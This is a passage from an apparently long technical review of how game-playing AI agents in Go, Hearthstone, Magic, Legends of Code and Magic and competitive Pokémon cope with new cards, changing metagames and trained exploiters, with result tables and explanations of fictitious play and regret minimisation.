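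According to Wu, the examples added to KataGo's training let it correctly evaluate the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because the network will continue to misevaluate some unusual combinations of a large ring and its surroundings. The improvement may be enough for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, but a player trying to beat it needs only one of the remaining cases.

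In all these experiments, the program stayed frozen while the adversary learned. A human player who lost a ring of stones this way could become suspicious in the next game, but KataGo would make the same mistake again. Tseng and colleagues propose letting the program update itself while an opponent is still learning how to exploit it, but they did not test this defence.

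## Hearthstone, Magic and Legends of Code and Magic: cards absent from training

KataGo lost to a new strategy in a game with fixed rules, but collectible card games themselves keep changing as publishers add cards. In games such as Magic: The Gathering and Hearthstone, each player builds a deck from a large collection of cards and uses it in a battle, usually to bring the opponent's health down to zero. A new Magic set has 200 to 300 cards, mostly new and often with new rules (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024, *Learning With Generalised Card Representations for "Magic: The Gathering"*). By Haluška and Schmid's count, Hearthstone had roughly 4,500 cards in March 2024.

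A new card can hurt an agent in two ways. The agent may misplay the card or fail to defend against it. Even if the agent handles the card perfectly, other players change their decks in response. Some build around the card, others add cards that counter it, and decks that lose to it become rare. Dockhorn and Mostaghim (2019), in *Introducing the Hearthstone-AI Competition*, call this the dynamic metagame. In the invented game of Aggro, Control and Combo, the new Aggro card did not worsen the equal mix's results until players moved to Aggro.

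A real card release both gives the agent new cards and changes its opponents, but an experiment can change either one alone.

### Describing a card by number, attributes or text

The simplest way to tell a network which card it holds is to number the cards. In a game with 160 cards, the input is a list of 160 values, all 0 except for a 1 in the card's own position. If the first layer computes h = Wx, where W is a table of learned weights, then card 57 simply selects column 57 of W:

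h = w₅₇.

Training changes column 57 only when card 57 appears in a game, and a 161st card has no column. Developers can add one, as OpenAI did for new Dota 2 items, but a column of zeros makes every new card look identical, and a column of random values amounts to a random guess about the card. Identifying cards by number works well for familiar cards because the network can learn everything about each one separately, but for the same reason, nothing it has learned carries over to a new card.

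Attributes solve part of this problem. Suppose a creature costs 3, has attack 4 and defence 2, and has the ability *guard*, which forces enemies to attack it first. The first layer then computes

h = 3·w(cost) + 4·w(attack) + 2·w(defence) + w(guard).

Other cards have already trained all four columns, so the network starts with a reasonable estimate of a new creature. The estimate is less reliable for extreme values, and there is no column for an ability that no earlier card had.

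A card's text can describe abilities that were absent from training. A sentence encoder, a language model that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, accepts any card text and tends to give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. But a small change in wording can make a helpful card harmful, as with "draw a card" and "your opponent draws a card", so an agent still has to learn how the wording affects play.

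*DraftFM* (2026), a model for choosing Magic cards from a set on its first day, uses both card attributes and text. It describes every card, old or new, with 775 values, 391 for attributes and 384 for text. It counts abilities that were missing from the training sets as unrecognised. The text includes the reminder often printed in brackets after an ability, because this may be the only definition of a new one.

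### Legends of Code and Magic: new cards in every game

Jakub Kowalski and Radosław Miernik designed Legends of Code and Magic and ran competitions in it. In version 1.2, players drafted 30-card decks from a fixed list of 160 cards, choosing one of three cards each time. *Summarizing Strategy Card Game AI Competition* (Kowalski and Miernik, 2023) reports that agents could get excellent results with a drafting strategy written in advance. Coac, the winner of the first competition in 2019, always took the offered card that was highest in a fixed ranking and won 94% of its games. In an earlier online contest, many participants had copied the rankings of the top players.

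Such a ranking has the same limitation as a card number, because it assigns values only to known cards. Version 1.5 made these rankings useless by generating 120 new cards before each game. Players build a 30-card deck from them, with at most two copies of each card. The generator also produces badly balanced cards, such as one that deals 99 damage for free and one that does nothing, so an agent has to work out a card's value from its attributes.

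Version 1.5 also changed the format in which programs communicate with the game, so none of the old agents could run, and it is impossible to say how much they would have lost. But Inspirai, the agent that came third in 2022, built its decks with a scoring formula adapted from Coac, one of the old agents.

The generated cards in version 1.5 test whether an agent can handle new combinations of familiar attributes and abilities. There are few of these, and every agent could prepare for them, whereas a new Magic set can contain an ability that nobody has seen before.

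### How ByteRL learned to build decks and play them

ByteRL, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, won the 2022 competition with a win rate of 84.4%. The next two agents won 75.0% and 67.6% of their games, and no other agent won more than 42.1%. The top three all used neural networks, whereas search programs had won every competition under version 1.2.

*Mastering Strategy Card Game (Legends of Code and Magic) via End-to-End Policy* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how ByteRL uses a single network both to choose cards and to play them. Earlier agents usually had a separate method for each. The network computes a representation of each card from its attributes and represents the deck as the average of its cards' representations. ByteRL's only reward comes from the result of the battle, so it learns which cards to choose based on whether it later wins with them. A version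 of this design won 65.5% of its games against a baseline that trained the two stages in turn. An agent with a neural network for each stage, also trained in turn, won 56.5% against the same baseline.

ByteRL's opponents come from a variant of fictitious self-play. Let σ₁ to σₖ be the opponent's policies in the first k rounds, and let u(π, σ) be the expected result of π against σ. The next policy is the π that maximises

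η · [u(π, σ₁) + … + u(π, σₖ) + u(π, σₖ)] + H(π).

H(π) is the entropy of π, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. η sets how much the results count relative to H. The entropy term makes this *smooth* fictitious play, because the learner moves towards a best response instead of jumping to a single strategy. The method is *optimistic* because it counts the newest opponent twice, as a guess at what the opponent will do next. With four past policies, the newest gets 40% of the weight and the others get 20% each.

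In ordinary fictitious self-play, only the average of the policies approaches a Nash equilibrium. Counting the newest opponent twice makes the newest policy itself converge, so the researchers can use the latest network instead of training another to imitate the average. But the proof requires an exact solution in every round, and reinforcement learning finds only an approximate one, so the final agent could still be far from equilibrium.

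In the competition, ByteRL won 84.4% of its games while drafting from card pools and playing against programs it had not encountered in training. Those programs were fixed, however, and their developers had no chance to study ByteRL first.

Xi and colleagues also trained a separate version for the 160 fixed cards. It won 94.6% of its games against the previous year's agents, and 84% to 88% against each of the three strongest. Learning therefore beat hand-made rankings even with fixed cards, where such rankings worked.

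### Exploiters that used ByteRL's own decks

Haluška and Schmid tried to beat ByteRL in version 1.5 of Legends of Code and Magic. They recorded over 125,000 games between two copies of ByteRL and trained a network to imitate its moves. The imitator won 42.4% of its games against ByteRL, although, unlike ByteRL, it had no memory of earlier turns. They then trained the imitator further by reinforcement learning against a frozen ByteRL.

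They limited the number of card pools (generated sets of 120 cards) to control the difficulty. The table shows the exploiters' win rates, averaged over five training runs.

| Card pools | Started from the imitator | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90.4% | 81.2% |
| 64 | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| 128 | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| 256 | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| 512 | 73.4% | 53.3% |
| 1,024 | 54.2% | 41.8% |

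ByteRL was the same in every row, so the decline reflects how well the exploiters learned. The 32-pool exploiters trained repeatedly on the same 3,840 cards, while ByteRL had trained on freshly generated ones. Some of the 90.4% may therefore come from knowing those cards better rather than from a weakness in ByteRL that would also appear with other cards. Testing these exploiters on new pools would distinguish the two explanations, but Haluška and Schmid, who call their results preliminary, do not report such a test.

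The result for 1,024 pools is close to a draw. Each run ended with 100 test games, so five runs give a margin of error of about four percentage points. Training stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the exploiter's recent win rate passed 75%, so the exploiters with few pools and those with 1,024 might both have reached higher win rates with more training.

The attack covered only the battle. ByteRL drafted the decks for both sides, so the exploiters could not look for card combinations that ByteRL undervalues or build a deck to counter its usual deck. An exploiter that also drafted might do better, although it would have more to learn.

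Training on varied cards let ByteRL judge cards that no ranking could cover. It may also have made ByteRL harder to exploit, because a trick that depends on particular cards is little use when the next game has different ones. But ByteRL still didn't play battles well enough to withstand an opponent that had practised against it on a few hundred pools. It had trained only against versions of itself, and varying the cards, like randomising unit speeds for OpenAI's one-on-one bot, doesn't expose an agent to the strategies that a determined opponent would choose.

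### The same method on 350 Hearthstone cards

The ByteDance team then applied the method to Hearthstone in *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023). They used the game roughly as it stood in April 2015, with just over 350 cards and three of its heroes. A hero determines which special cards a player can use.

At first the agent also learned which hero to choose. It came to choose the hunter almost every time, which removed the other heroes from its opponent population, so it played well only when both sides were hunters. The researchers went back to choosing heroes at random. They also made the first few deck choices random in half of the training games, which led to decks more like those people build but did not raise the win rate.

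The finished agent played a Hearthstone streamer who had once ranked in the top ten in China, and won two best-of-five matches 3–0. Another version, which could see some of the cards in the streamer's deck, won 3–1 and 3–2. The streamer built his own decks and could practise for as long as he liked against a weaker version of the agent, so the matches tested the agent against unfamiliar opposition, but they included no cards that were new to it. If anything, it was the streamer who had to adjust to different content, because he had to return to an old version of the game. The version that couldn't see any of his deck played only six games, which is too few to show how well it would do once players had learned how it played.

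### Cardsformer: predicting what a card will do

*Cardsformer* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested a Hearthstone agent on cards that were absent from training. The agent has two networks and represents each card by its attributes and a sentence encoder's embedding of its text.

The first network takes the current position and a possible action, and predicts the state of the heroes and minions (the creatures on the board) after that action. Xia and colleagues trained it on 10,000 games of random moves with 20 decks, whose cards had 186 different descriptions. They randomised the cards' attack, health and other values in these games to prevent the network from recognising cards by their values and ignoring their descriptions.

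The second network learns by self-play to estimate the value of each action, Q. It receives the position, the action and the first network's prediction. It doesn't need experience with a new card that deals two damage, as long as the first network correctly predicts that the target will lose two health. The predicted health of the opponent's hero influenced the second network's estimates more than any other input.

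Xia and colleagues compared the full agent with a version that had no prediction network and used card numbers instead of text. After equal training, the full agent won about 70% of games against that version on the training decks. The version with card numbers could not run on new cards, so the two could not be compared there.

The main test used three decks, in which 10, 20 or all 30 cards were new. The opponents were search programs. The strongest, Dynamic Lookahead, had won the 2020 Hearthstone AI Competition. It simulates up to three actions ahead and scores the results with a hand-written formula. The table shows Cardsformer's win rates over 1,000 games.

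| Opponent | No new cards | 10 new | 20 new | 30 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Lookahead | 78.0% | 70.7% | 64.0% | 47.5% |
| Aggressive tree search | 92.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| Controlling tree search | 94.1% | 89.6% | 87.7% | 89.7% |

With a deck it had never trained on, Cardsformer lost 30 points against the strongest program but stayed close to even. The opponent had an advantage because a programmer had already written the exact effect of each new card into its search simulator.

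The size of the drop in win rate is hard to interpret because the test decks differ from the training decks in strength and style as well as in cards, and some may suit Cardsformer better. Its win rate rose against the aggressive program, although unfamiliar cards alone should have lowered it against every opponent. To isolate the effect of new cards, the researchers could have trained a second copy of Cardsformer on the test decks and compared the two copies in the same games.

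The new cards were also fairly easy. Xia and colleagues left out cards with unusual triggers because the prediction network could not handle them. The network correctly predicted the effect of Drain Life, which deals two damage and restores two health, but failed on Lorewalker Cho, which gives a copy of every spell to the other player. A real expansion contains both kinds of card, and the unusual ones often lead players to invent new decks.

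### A language model trained on card and deck descriptions

In *Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning for Generalization* (2025), Xia, Fang and colleagues replaced the general sentence encoder with T5, a fairly small language model that they trained further on Hearthstone. T5 learned to produce a card's description from its name and to link the contents of more than 5,000 decks to short strategy summaries written by GPT-4. The playing agent uses T5's internal representations of the cards and of its own deck's strategy. During self-play, the agent also learns to predict its own representation of the next position, a task similar to that of Cardsformer's prediction network.

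The researchers tested the agent on five decks with different shares of new cards, up to half in one deck. The agent, Cardsformer and GPT-4o each played against the same three levels of tree search.

| Tree search | T5 agent | Cardsformer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 96% | 82% | 60% |
| Level 1 | 76% | 68% | 24% |
| Level 2 | 68% | 48% | 12% |

GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, received the position as text and had no training in the game. It could understand the card descriptions as well as T5 could, and probably better, so its low scores suggest that most of the difficulty is in using a card at the right time. Newer models may do better.

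The table combines all five decks and has no separate result for familiar cards, so it doesn't show how much the new cards hurt the agent's performance. The researchers don't give the number of games either. Every percentage is an even number, as it would be with 50 games per pairing, and with 50 games a result of 68% would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

The term "unseen" is also ambiguous. A card could be missing from the self-play games but present in the descriptions that T5 trained on. That would be a fair advantage in practice, since publishers release a card's text before anyone plays it. But the agent would then need further language training for each new set, whereas Cardsformer's encoder can process a new description immediately.

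### What a fixed search program leaves out

Both Hearthstone experiments measured the first kind of harm, an agent misplaying unfamiliar cards. They could not measure the second, which comes from opponents adapting, because a search program plays the deck it receives and scores positions with the same formula after every release. If a new card makes early attacks much stronger, the program doesn't switch to a deck with more early defence. It also doesn't adjust its play if an agent always plays the card on turn three.

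If an agent learns to use such a card well, its win rate against the search program goes up. On a public ladder, however, players would soon add counters to the card, and the same agent with the same deck might start to lose. Conversely, an agent that plays a new card badly could do well for a while if most players are experimenting with weak decks.

The Hearthstone AI Competition came closer to testing agents against changing opponents. In one track, the organisers kept three of the six decks secret until developers had submitted their agents. In the other, developers chose their own decks and had to guess what others would bring. Both tracks tested agents against unfamiliar decks, but the cards were already in the simulator, and nobody could change a deck in response to results once the tournament began.

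A fuller test would add new cards after the agent is trained, then let the other players (people or learning agents) rebuild their decks over several rounds. Researchers could record the agent's win rate before the rebuilding, to measure how well it plays the new cards, and again afterward, to include the effect of the new metagame.

### Magic: predicting what people will pick

In a Magic draft, up to eight players each open a pack of 13 to 15 cards, take one and pass the rest on. After three packs, each player builds a deck of at least 40 cards from those they picked. Researchers can use millions of recorded drafts to test new cards without an agent that can play the whole game.

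Bertram and colleagues trained networks to predict which card a person would take, given the cards that person already had. Their network places the unfinished deck and each available card as points in the same space, and it predicts the card nearest to the deck. For each pick in the data, training reduces

max(d(deck, chosen card) − d(deck, rejected card) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance between two points. The loss is zero once the chosen card is closer than the rejected one by at least 1.

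They trained the network on a single set, with different card descriptions, and measured how often it predicted the human choice in drafts of that set and of other sets. Random guessing would be right about 22% of the time.

| Card description | Same set | Unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | 67.8% | Cannot run |
| Random values | 67.9% | 23.8% |
| Picture of the card | 68.1% | 31.1% |
| Attributes and text | 67.8% | 33.6% |
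| Attributes, text and picture | 67.8% | 35.6% |
| Usage statistics | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Attributes, text, picture and statistics | 68.0% | 42.9% |

The clearest evidence that card descriptions matter for new cards, and hardly at all for old ones, comes from comparing real attributes with random values. Random values worked as well as real attributes on the familiar set, because the network had enough examples to learn each card separately, but they were almost useless on unseen sets.

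Accuracy on new cards improved greatly with more varied training data. After training on 75 million picks from many sets, the network predicted 55.4% of picks in a set it had never seen. Further training on that set raised this to 62.3%, but accuracy on the older sets fell from 66.5% to 58.0%. A network trained from scratch on the new set eventually did as well on that set, but took longer.

The 55.4% is too optimistic for the day a set is released. The network's input included usage statistics, such as how often players pick a card and how often they win with it, and Bertram and colleagues point out that these are unavailable for a new set. Removing them lowered accuracy from 42.9% to 35.6% in the smaller experiment, but the researchers did not repeat the larger experiment without them.

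The network also learns people's mistakes, so a correct prediction is not necessarily a good pick. Rigaux and Kashima (2026), in *Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic: the Gathering"*, instead trained a network on eleven sets to predict win rates and used it to rank decks from a twelfth. They scored the ranking by its rank correlation with the actual results, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. Even a perfect model would score only about 0.23, because a deck's run ends after seven wins or three losses, and luck strongly affects the results of so few games.

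The network scored 0.088 on the new set with card text alone and 0.153 with usage statistics added. The text-only network reached 0.164 after training on the new set's first four days of games.

A card's text gives its effect, but the card's value depends on the rest of the set and on what other players draft. A low-mana removal spell, for example, is better when opponents rely on a few large creatures. Four days of results contain some of that information, but they reflect both the cards and the players' early habits, so the improvement can't show how much of the original error came from misjudging cards and how much from not knowing the metagame.

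A card that is new to a drafting experiment may still have appeared in a language model's training data. *UrzaGPT* (2025) tested GPT-4o on draft picks without special training. GPT-4o matched the human choice 43% of the time when the prompt gave only card names, and 38% when it gave the full text. With 100 picks per test, the difference could be chance. But a model that does this well from names alone must have learned about the cards before, so old sets are a poor test of how it would handle a new set.

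### A Magic benchmark that changes the opponent's deck

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games*, introduced a benchmark in which agents play full games of Magic. It has 56 cards and five decks. In its transfer test, an agent trains against four opposing decks and then plays against the fifth.

A standard reinforcement learning agent won 76.1% of its games against the decks used in training and 80.8% against decks held out of training. A second agent, which used a hand-made model of cause and effect in the game, won 72.6% and 76.8%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the held-out opponents were probably easier, and they don't claim that either agent solved the problem of transfer. The results came from only two training runs per agent.

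Differences between decks could easily hide a real loss of performance. In the benchmark's main test, the standard agent won 67.8% of its games with an aggressive red deck but 20.6% with a slow control deck. That 47-point gap is much larger than the change of almost five points in the transfer test. A better test would compare two agents playing against the fifth deck, one that had trained against it and one that hadn't.

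The benchmark can test one kind of strategy shift, in which the opponent plays an unfamiliar deck built from existing cards. This held-out deck may contain cards the agent has never faced, but the benchmark doesn't add cards to the game or put new ones in the agent's own deck. The opponents are also fixed, so they can't change their decks after losing. To represent a new Magic set, the benchmark would need cards from outside the 56 and opponents that rebuild their decks around them.

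## Competitive Pokémon: more teams, trained exploiters and equilibrium search

Pokémon players build a team before the match, much as card game players build a deck. They choose from a large and changing pool, and a team's strength depends on what other players bring. Unlike in most card games, both players choose their moves at the same time, so an opponent who can predict an agent's next move can exploit it immediately, even if the move would be sensible against anyone else.

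### The doubles format

In the official tournament format, the Video Game Championships (VGC), each player brings six Pokémon. After seeing the opponent's six, each player secretly chooses four for the battle and which two of them start, giving each player 90 options before the first turn.

Each turn, both players choose a move or a switch for each of their two active Pokémon, and the game then carries out all the choices. A player loses when all four of their Pokémon have fainted. Players need to predict each other's choices. For example, the move Protect blocks attacks on the Pokémon that uses it, but wastes that Pokémon's turn if the opponent attacks its partner.

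Players also choose each Pokémon's ability, item, moves and stats. Angliss and colleagues estimate that there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to set up a single Pokémon. With six Pokémon from about 750 species, the number of possible teams is

(ways to choose 6 species from 750) × (5 × 10^20)^6 ≈ 10^139.

Many of these teams differ only slightly in their stats, and most would be useless, so players choose from a far smaller set. Major tournaments also use open team sheets, which reveal everything about the opponent's team except the exact stats. During a battle, a player still has to guess those stats and which Pokémon the opponent has in reserve.

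The rules rotate, so content shift is part of the official game. In the battles used for VGC-Bench, each player could change one Pokémon's type once per battle. Regulation M-B, a 2026 rule set, has a different once-per-battle mechanic called Mega Evolution.

### Forecasting the metagame after a ban

Game developers would like to know which characters players will use after a change to the game. Saravanan and Guzdial tried to forecast this by simulating battles on Pokémon Showdown, a popular online simulator. They used singles, in which each player has one active Pokémon. Showdown's community sorts Pokémon into tiers by popularity and sometimes bans one that is too strong for its tier. For four past bans, each from a different tier, the researchers tried to reproduce which Pokémon players used afterwards.

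They trained one agent by self-play for about a million steps and also used a hand-written one, both meant to play like an average person. By Showdown's estimate, the trained agent had a 42% chance of beating a randomly chosen player on the ladder, and the hand-written one had 49%. For each ban, the agents played 450,000 battles, representing three months of play, with teams that a separate program built. The forecast was a list of the 40 most-used Pokémon.

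The table compares the trained agent's forecasts with the real top 40 after each ban. It also includes a much simpler forecast, made by deleting the banned Pokémon from the old list and moving the others up.

| Banned Pokémon (tier) | Overlap, simulation | Overlap, simple deletion | Correlation of rank changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyurem (OverUsed) | 97.5% | 95.0% | 0.19 |
| Aegislash (UnderUsed) | 100% | 97.5% | −0.15 |
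| Blastoise (NeverUsed) | 95.0% | 92.5% | −0.06 |
| Vanilluxe (PU) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.12 |

The simulation's overlap of 97.5% is only slightly better than that of simple deletion, and the two methods never differ by more than one Pokémon out of 40. The correlations in the last column measure whether the Pokémon that rose or fell in the forecast also did so in reality, and none is statistically significant. The simulation got the average size of the rank changes about right, but it did not predict which Pokémon would rise or fall.

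The way the program built teams may explain this. It scored each Pokémon by multiplying its usage rate by the total of its base stats. The score did not include win rates, so the results of the simulated battles had no effect on later teams. This also explains why the trained and hand-written agents gave almost identical forecasts. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed little, and most of the accuracy came from usage rates before the ban.

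In another test, the researchers removed all bans, started without any usage data and let win rates influence the teams. The simulation identified fewer of the top-tier Pokémon than a list sorted by basic stats alone.

### Training on more teams

VGC-Bench tests whether training on more teams helps an agent cope with unfamiliar ones. In the paper's final version, published in 2026, Angliss and colleagues trained agents on 1, 4, 16 or 64 teams, with five training runs for each number. They took the best method for each number of teams and had the four resulting agents play one another. The agents played one set of games with the team all four had trained with and another with 72 teams none of them had trained with. The table shows how often the agent with fewer training teams won.

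| Pairing (training teams) | Shared team | Unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 4 | 69.9% | 40.5% |
| 1 against 16 | 74.0% | 37.5% |
| 1 against 64 | 69.8% | 33.1% |
| 4 against 16 | 59.4% | 45.3% |
| 4 against 64 | 67.2% | 42.2% |
| 16 against 64 | 64.4% | 43.6% |

In every pairing, the agent with fewer training teams won with the shared team and lost with the unseen ones. An agent trained on 64 teams gets less practice with each. The researchers also suspect that this kind of network cannot store how so many Pokémon, moves and items affect one another.

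The 2025 preprint had reported a steeper trade-off for agents trained on 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. In 100-game matches, the one-team agent beat the 30-team agent 92–8 on the shared team but lost 67–33 on four unseen teams. The final figures are more reliable because they come from 1,000 games per pairing and many more unseen teams.

Both tests compare the agents only with one another. The 64-team agent won 66.9% of its games against the one-team agent on unseen teams, but it may have won because it played those teams well or because the one-team agent played them very badly. The unseen teams also resembled the training teams. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was about 0.5, and the closest pairs scored about 0.95. The result shows that the agents learned something about new combinations, but it provides little evidence of how they would handle a new Pokémon or a new set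 of rules.

With more teams, the cross-play results also came closer to a simple ranking. With one team, the preprint's agents had formed the cycle described earlier: fictitious play beat its imitation-trained counterpart, which beat double oracle, which beat fictitious play. In another cycle, a hand-written program beat the double-oracle agent in all 100 games but lost 60–40 to the fictitious-play agent. Such cycles may still have existed with more teams. The researchers suggest that averaging over many team pairings hides effects specific to any one pairing.

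### Exploiters and repeated games against people

Training on more teams did not make the agents harder to exploit. The preprint's exploiters, which started from an imitation policy, took 3 million training steps to reach win rates of about 100%. For the final version, Angliss and colleagues also trained exploiters from random weights. Almost all of these also reached about 100%, though the one-team agent did noticeably better against them than the other agents did.

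Every exploiter in the final version used the same single team, whichever agent it attacked. The 64-team agent therefore had to play with a team it used relatively poorly. An exploiter that had to win with many teams would find it harder, just as ByteRL's exploiters did worse when they trained on more card pools. Broad training did not protect an agent playing with one particular team, but it could still make it harder to learn an attack that works across many teams.

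People also learned to beat the one-team agent. The researchers asked three players to look for weaknesses over five games in a row, with unlimited time to think. The agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced player who co-wrote the paper. It also beat Aaron Traylor, a regional champion who has played at several World Championships, but the paper doesn't give the score.

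The testers reported that the agent was strong at first but played noticeably worse in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. Angliss and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. The conditions also favoured the agent, because both sides used the only team it had trained with.

### Metamon: learning from human battles

People use many more teams and styles than a small training pool contains, so human games are a source of variety. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 475,000 recorded human battles. Their system, Metamon, plays singles under the rules of the first four generations of Pokémon games and doesn't search ahead.

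Showdown records a battle as a spectator sees it, so the researchers first had to reconstruct what each player knew. They then used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from saved games instead of new ones. In one version, the policy copies a recorded action a only if its estimated advantage is positive:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − average Q of the policy's own choices.

Here h is the history of the battle so far and Q is the estimated return. The policy learns to imitate the better human moves and ignore the worse ones.

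Because the network receives the whole history, it can pick up clues about the opponent's team and habits, but this also made it sensitive to which opponents appeared in its training data. The researchers had one agent play recent versions of itself, using teams modelled on those of top players, and trained it further on those games. It became much better at beating its earlier version, but its results against people improved only inconsistently. In the recorded battles, it played as if the human opponent were a copy of itself.

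The researchers added games with deliberately unrealistic teams and different opponents to the earlier agent's training data, until the data set was as large as the one in the realistic experiment. A strange team marks a game as artificial, so the network can learn how moves work from that game without predicting that people will play the same way. The added variety helped even though it made the training games less realistic.

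The best agent learned from this varied data and 50,000 newer human battles. Agents trained with artificial games had an estimated 64% to 80% chance of beating a random ladder player, depending on the generation, compared with 41% to 58% for the largest agent trained only on human battles. The best agent ranked in the top 10% of active players, but its training method had also changed, so the varied data may not explain the whole improvement.

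In long battles, Metamon's agents still sometimes began to make nonsensical moves, especially when the opponent had a rare team or an uncommon strategy. The researchers did not measure how often this happened or how many games the agents lost because of it.

The best agent's rating also fell once for a reason unrelated to its play. In first-generation battles, its estimated chance of beating a random player had settled at 79.9%. The estimate then fell over the next 100 games, when the researchers stopped avoiding a tournament in which top players had to use new accounts. Those accounts had low ratings, so a loss to an expert lowered the estimate as if the agent had lost to a beginner.

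Metamon has not been exposed to a major content shift, because the games it plays are more than 15 years old. Its training data goes back to 2014, and its training method assumes that past players resemble current ones, which the researchers acknowledge is false. Its agents did worse in tiers with fewer recorded battles. A new rule set would be harder still, because it would start with no recorded battles.

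### Solving each turn as a matrix game

An agent can rely less on remembered situations if it calculates what its moves will do. Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, describes a VGC agent that searches for an equilibrium at every decision. It uses *counterfactual regret minimization*, a method that poker programs made famous. PokaiTrainer chooses its actions in six steps:

1. It lists the sets of four Pokémon that the opponent may have brought and gives each a probability. There are 15 sets at first, and at most six once the opponent's starting pair is known.
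2. A policy network shortlists the opponent's likely actions. Each action covers both active Pokémon, and the list has 16 entries.
3. For each combination of its own action and an opponent's action, a simulator calculates the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
4. The agent looks further ahead from some of these outcomes and treats each later turn as another matrix game. Where it stops, a value network estimates who will win.
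5. The results fill a payoff table for each set the opponent may have brought. The agent solves these tables together to find a mix of actions for each side.
6. It draws its action at random from its own mix.

The simulator in step 3 has to handle many possible outcomes, because a single attack can do any of 16 amounts of damage, miss, or have an extra effect, and a turn can contain four attacks. Showdown's simulator picks one random outcome at a time, so estimating the probabilities would take many repetitions. Yu's simulator follows the possible outcomes together. It keeps all 16 damage amounts in one branch and splits them only when the difference matters, for example when some would knock out the target and others would not. In training, it kept at most eight branches for each combination of actions, which covered about 97% of the probability in a test.

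For step 5, let b(w) be the probability that the opponent brought set w, and let U_w(a, c) be the agent's expected result when it plays a and the opponent plays c. The agent looks for the mix π that achieves

max over π of min over σ of Σ b(w) · π(a) · σ_w(c) · U_w(a, c), summed over w, a and c.

The opponent has a separate mix σ_w for each set, while the agent has only one, because only the opponent knows which set they brought. The agent also assumes that the opponent knows the agent's reserves and stats, which makes its play cautious but prevents it from benefiting from keeping them secret.

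### How regret leads to an equilibrium

An invented example shows how the solver works. The agent can attack or raise its stats, and the opponent can attack or use Protect. The table gives the agent's chance of winning.

| | Opponent uses Protect | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attacks | 40% | 70% |
| Agent raises its stats | 60% | 40% |

The solver plays this game against itself for many rounds. After T rounds, the *regret* for action a is the amount the agent would have gained by always playing a:

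R(a) = Σ [u(a, σ_t) − u(π_t, σ_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

In the next round, the solver plays each action in proportion to its regret and gives no weight to actions with negative regret.

Suppose both sides start by choosing each action half the time. The agent wins 52.5% of games, but always attacking would have won 55% and always raising its stats 50%. The regrets are +2.5 and −2.5, so the agent attacks every time in round two. The opponent does the same calculation and always uses Protect. The agent now wins only 40%, while raising its stats would have won 60%. Its total regrets become 2.5 for attacking and 17.5 for raising its stats, so in round three it attacks 12.5% of the time.

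The two sides keep reacting to each other, but their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Here the agent attacks 40% of the time and raises its stats 60% of the time, a mix that wins 52% of games whatever the opponent does.

In a longer game, the solver keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can recognise. It weights them by how likely chance and the other player's choices are to lead to that situation, leaving out the probability of the player's own choices. This weighting makes the regret *counterfactual*. PokaiTrainer uses a version that gives later rounds more weight, and runs 300 rounds for the current turn and 100 for each later turn it considers.

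### What search adds to the network

The networks first trained on 122,804 recorded human battles. They then trained on 32 rounds of self-play with 663 public teams, learning from both the search's estimates and the game results. The policy network alone usually lost to a simple program that looks one turn ahead.

Yu also trained a policy by VGC-Bench's method, using 256,000 games of self-play. A network trained only to imitate people, using PokaiTrainer's search, beat this policy in 70.3% of games. After 32 rounds of self-play, the final network won about 80% of its games against the imitation network when both used the same search.

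These results support Angliss and colleagues' view that search could help agents handle many teams. A network without search has to learn how each combination of moves and items works. PokaiTrainer can calculate it, much as Cardsformer predicted a Hearthstone card's effect before deciding whether to play it. The comparison used Yu's own version of VGC-Bench's method, with different teams and rules, so it doesn't show how PokaiTrainer would perform against the published agents.

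### Equal results, unequal exploitability

To test whether the equilibrium mattered, Yu replaced the solver with decoupled UCT, a common alternative that does not generally reach an equilibrium. In decoupled UCT, each side tracks how well its own actions have done and favors those that have done well or have rarely been tried. Yu kept the networks, simulator and shortlists the same, and gave decoupled UCT ten times as many rounds as the solver.

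The two versions were almost equal when they played each other, with decoupled UCT winning 51.7% of 2,048 games. Against the simple one-turn program, decoupled UCT won 85.5% of games and the equilibrium solver won 78.5%. On these results alone, decoupled UCT would seem at least as good a choice.

Yu then tested both against a *local best response*, an opponent that chooses the best reply to the agent's strategy at each decision without planning a counter-strategy for the whole game. This opponent was also *informed*, meaning that it knew which Pokémon both sides had brought and the probability of each of the agent's actions, but not which action the agent would draw. The table shows how often this opponent won against three ways of using the solver's mix.

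| How the agent chooses | Against the equilibrium solver | Against decoupled UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the full mix | 49.6% | 83.6% |
| Draws from a sharpened mix | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Always plays the most probable action | 77.7% | 74.6% |

With the full mix, the best response had no measurable advantage over the equilibrium solver but beat decoupled UCT badly. Games between the two agents had not revealed this difference because neither was trying to exploit the other. Yu notes that decoupled UCT had converged poorly and still spread its choices over many weak actions. Running it for ten times as many rounds had only halved its exploitability within the payoff tables, so more computing time alone would probably not have closed the gap.

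The bottom row shows that calculating an equilibrium is not enough if the agent then plays predictably. In the invented example, the most probable action is to raise its stats. An agent that always does this wins only 40% of the time against an opponent who always attacks, instead of 52%.

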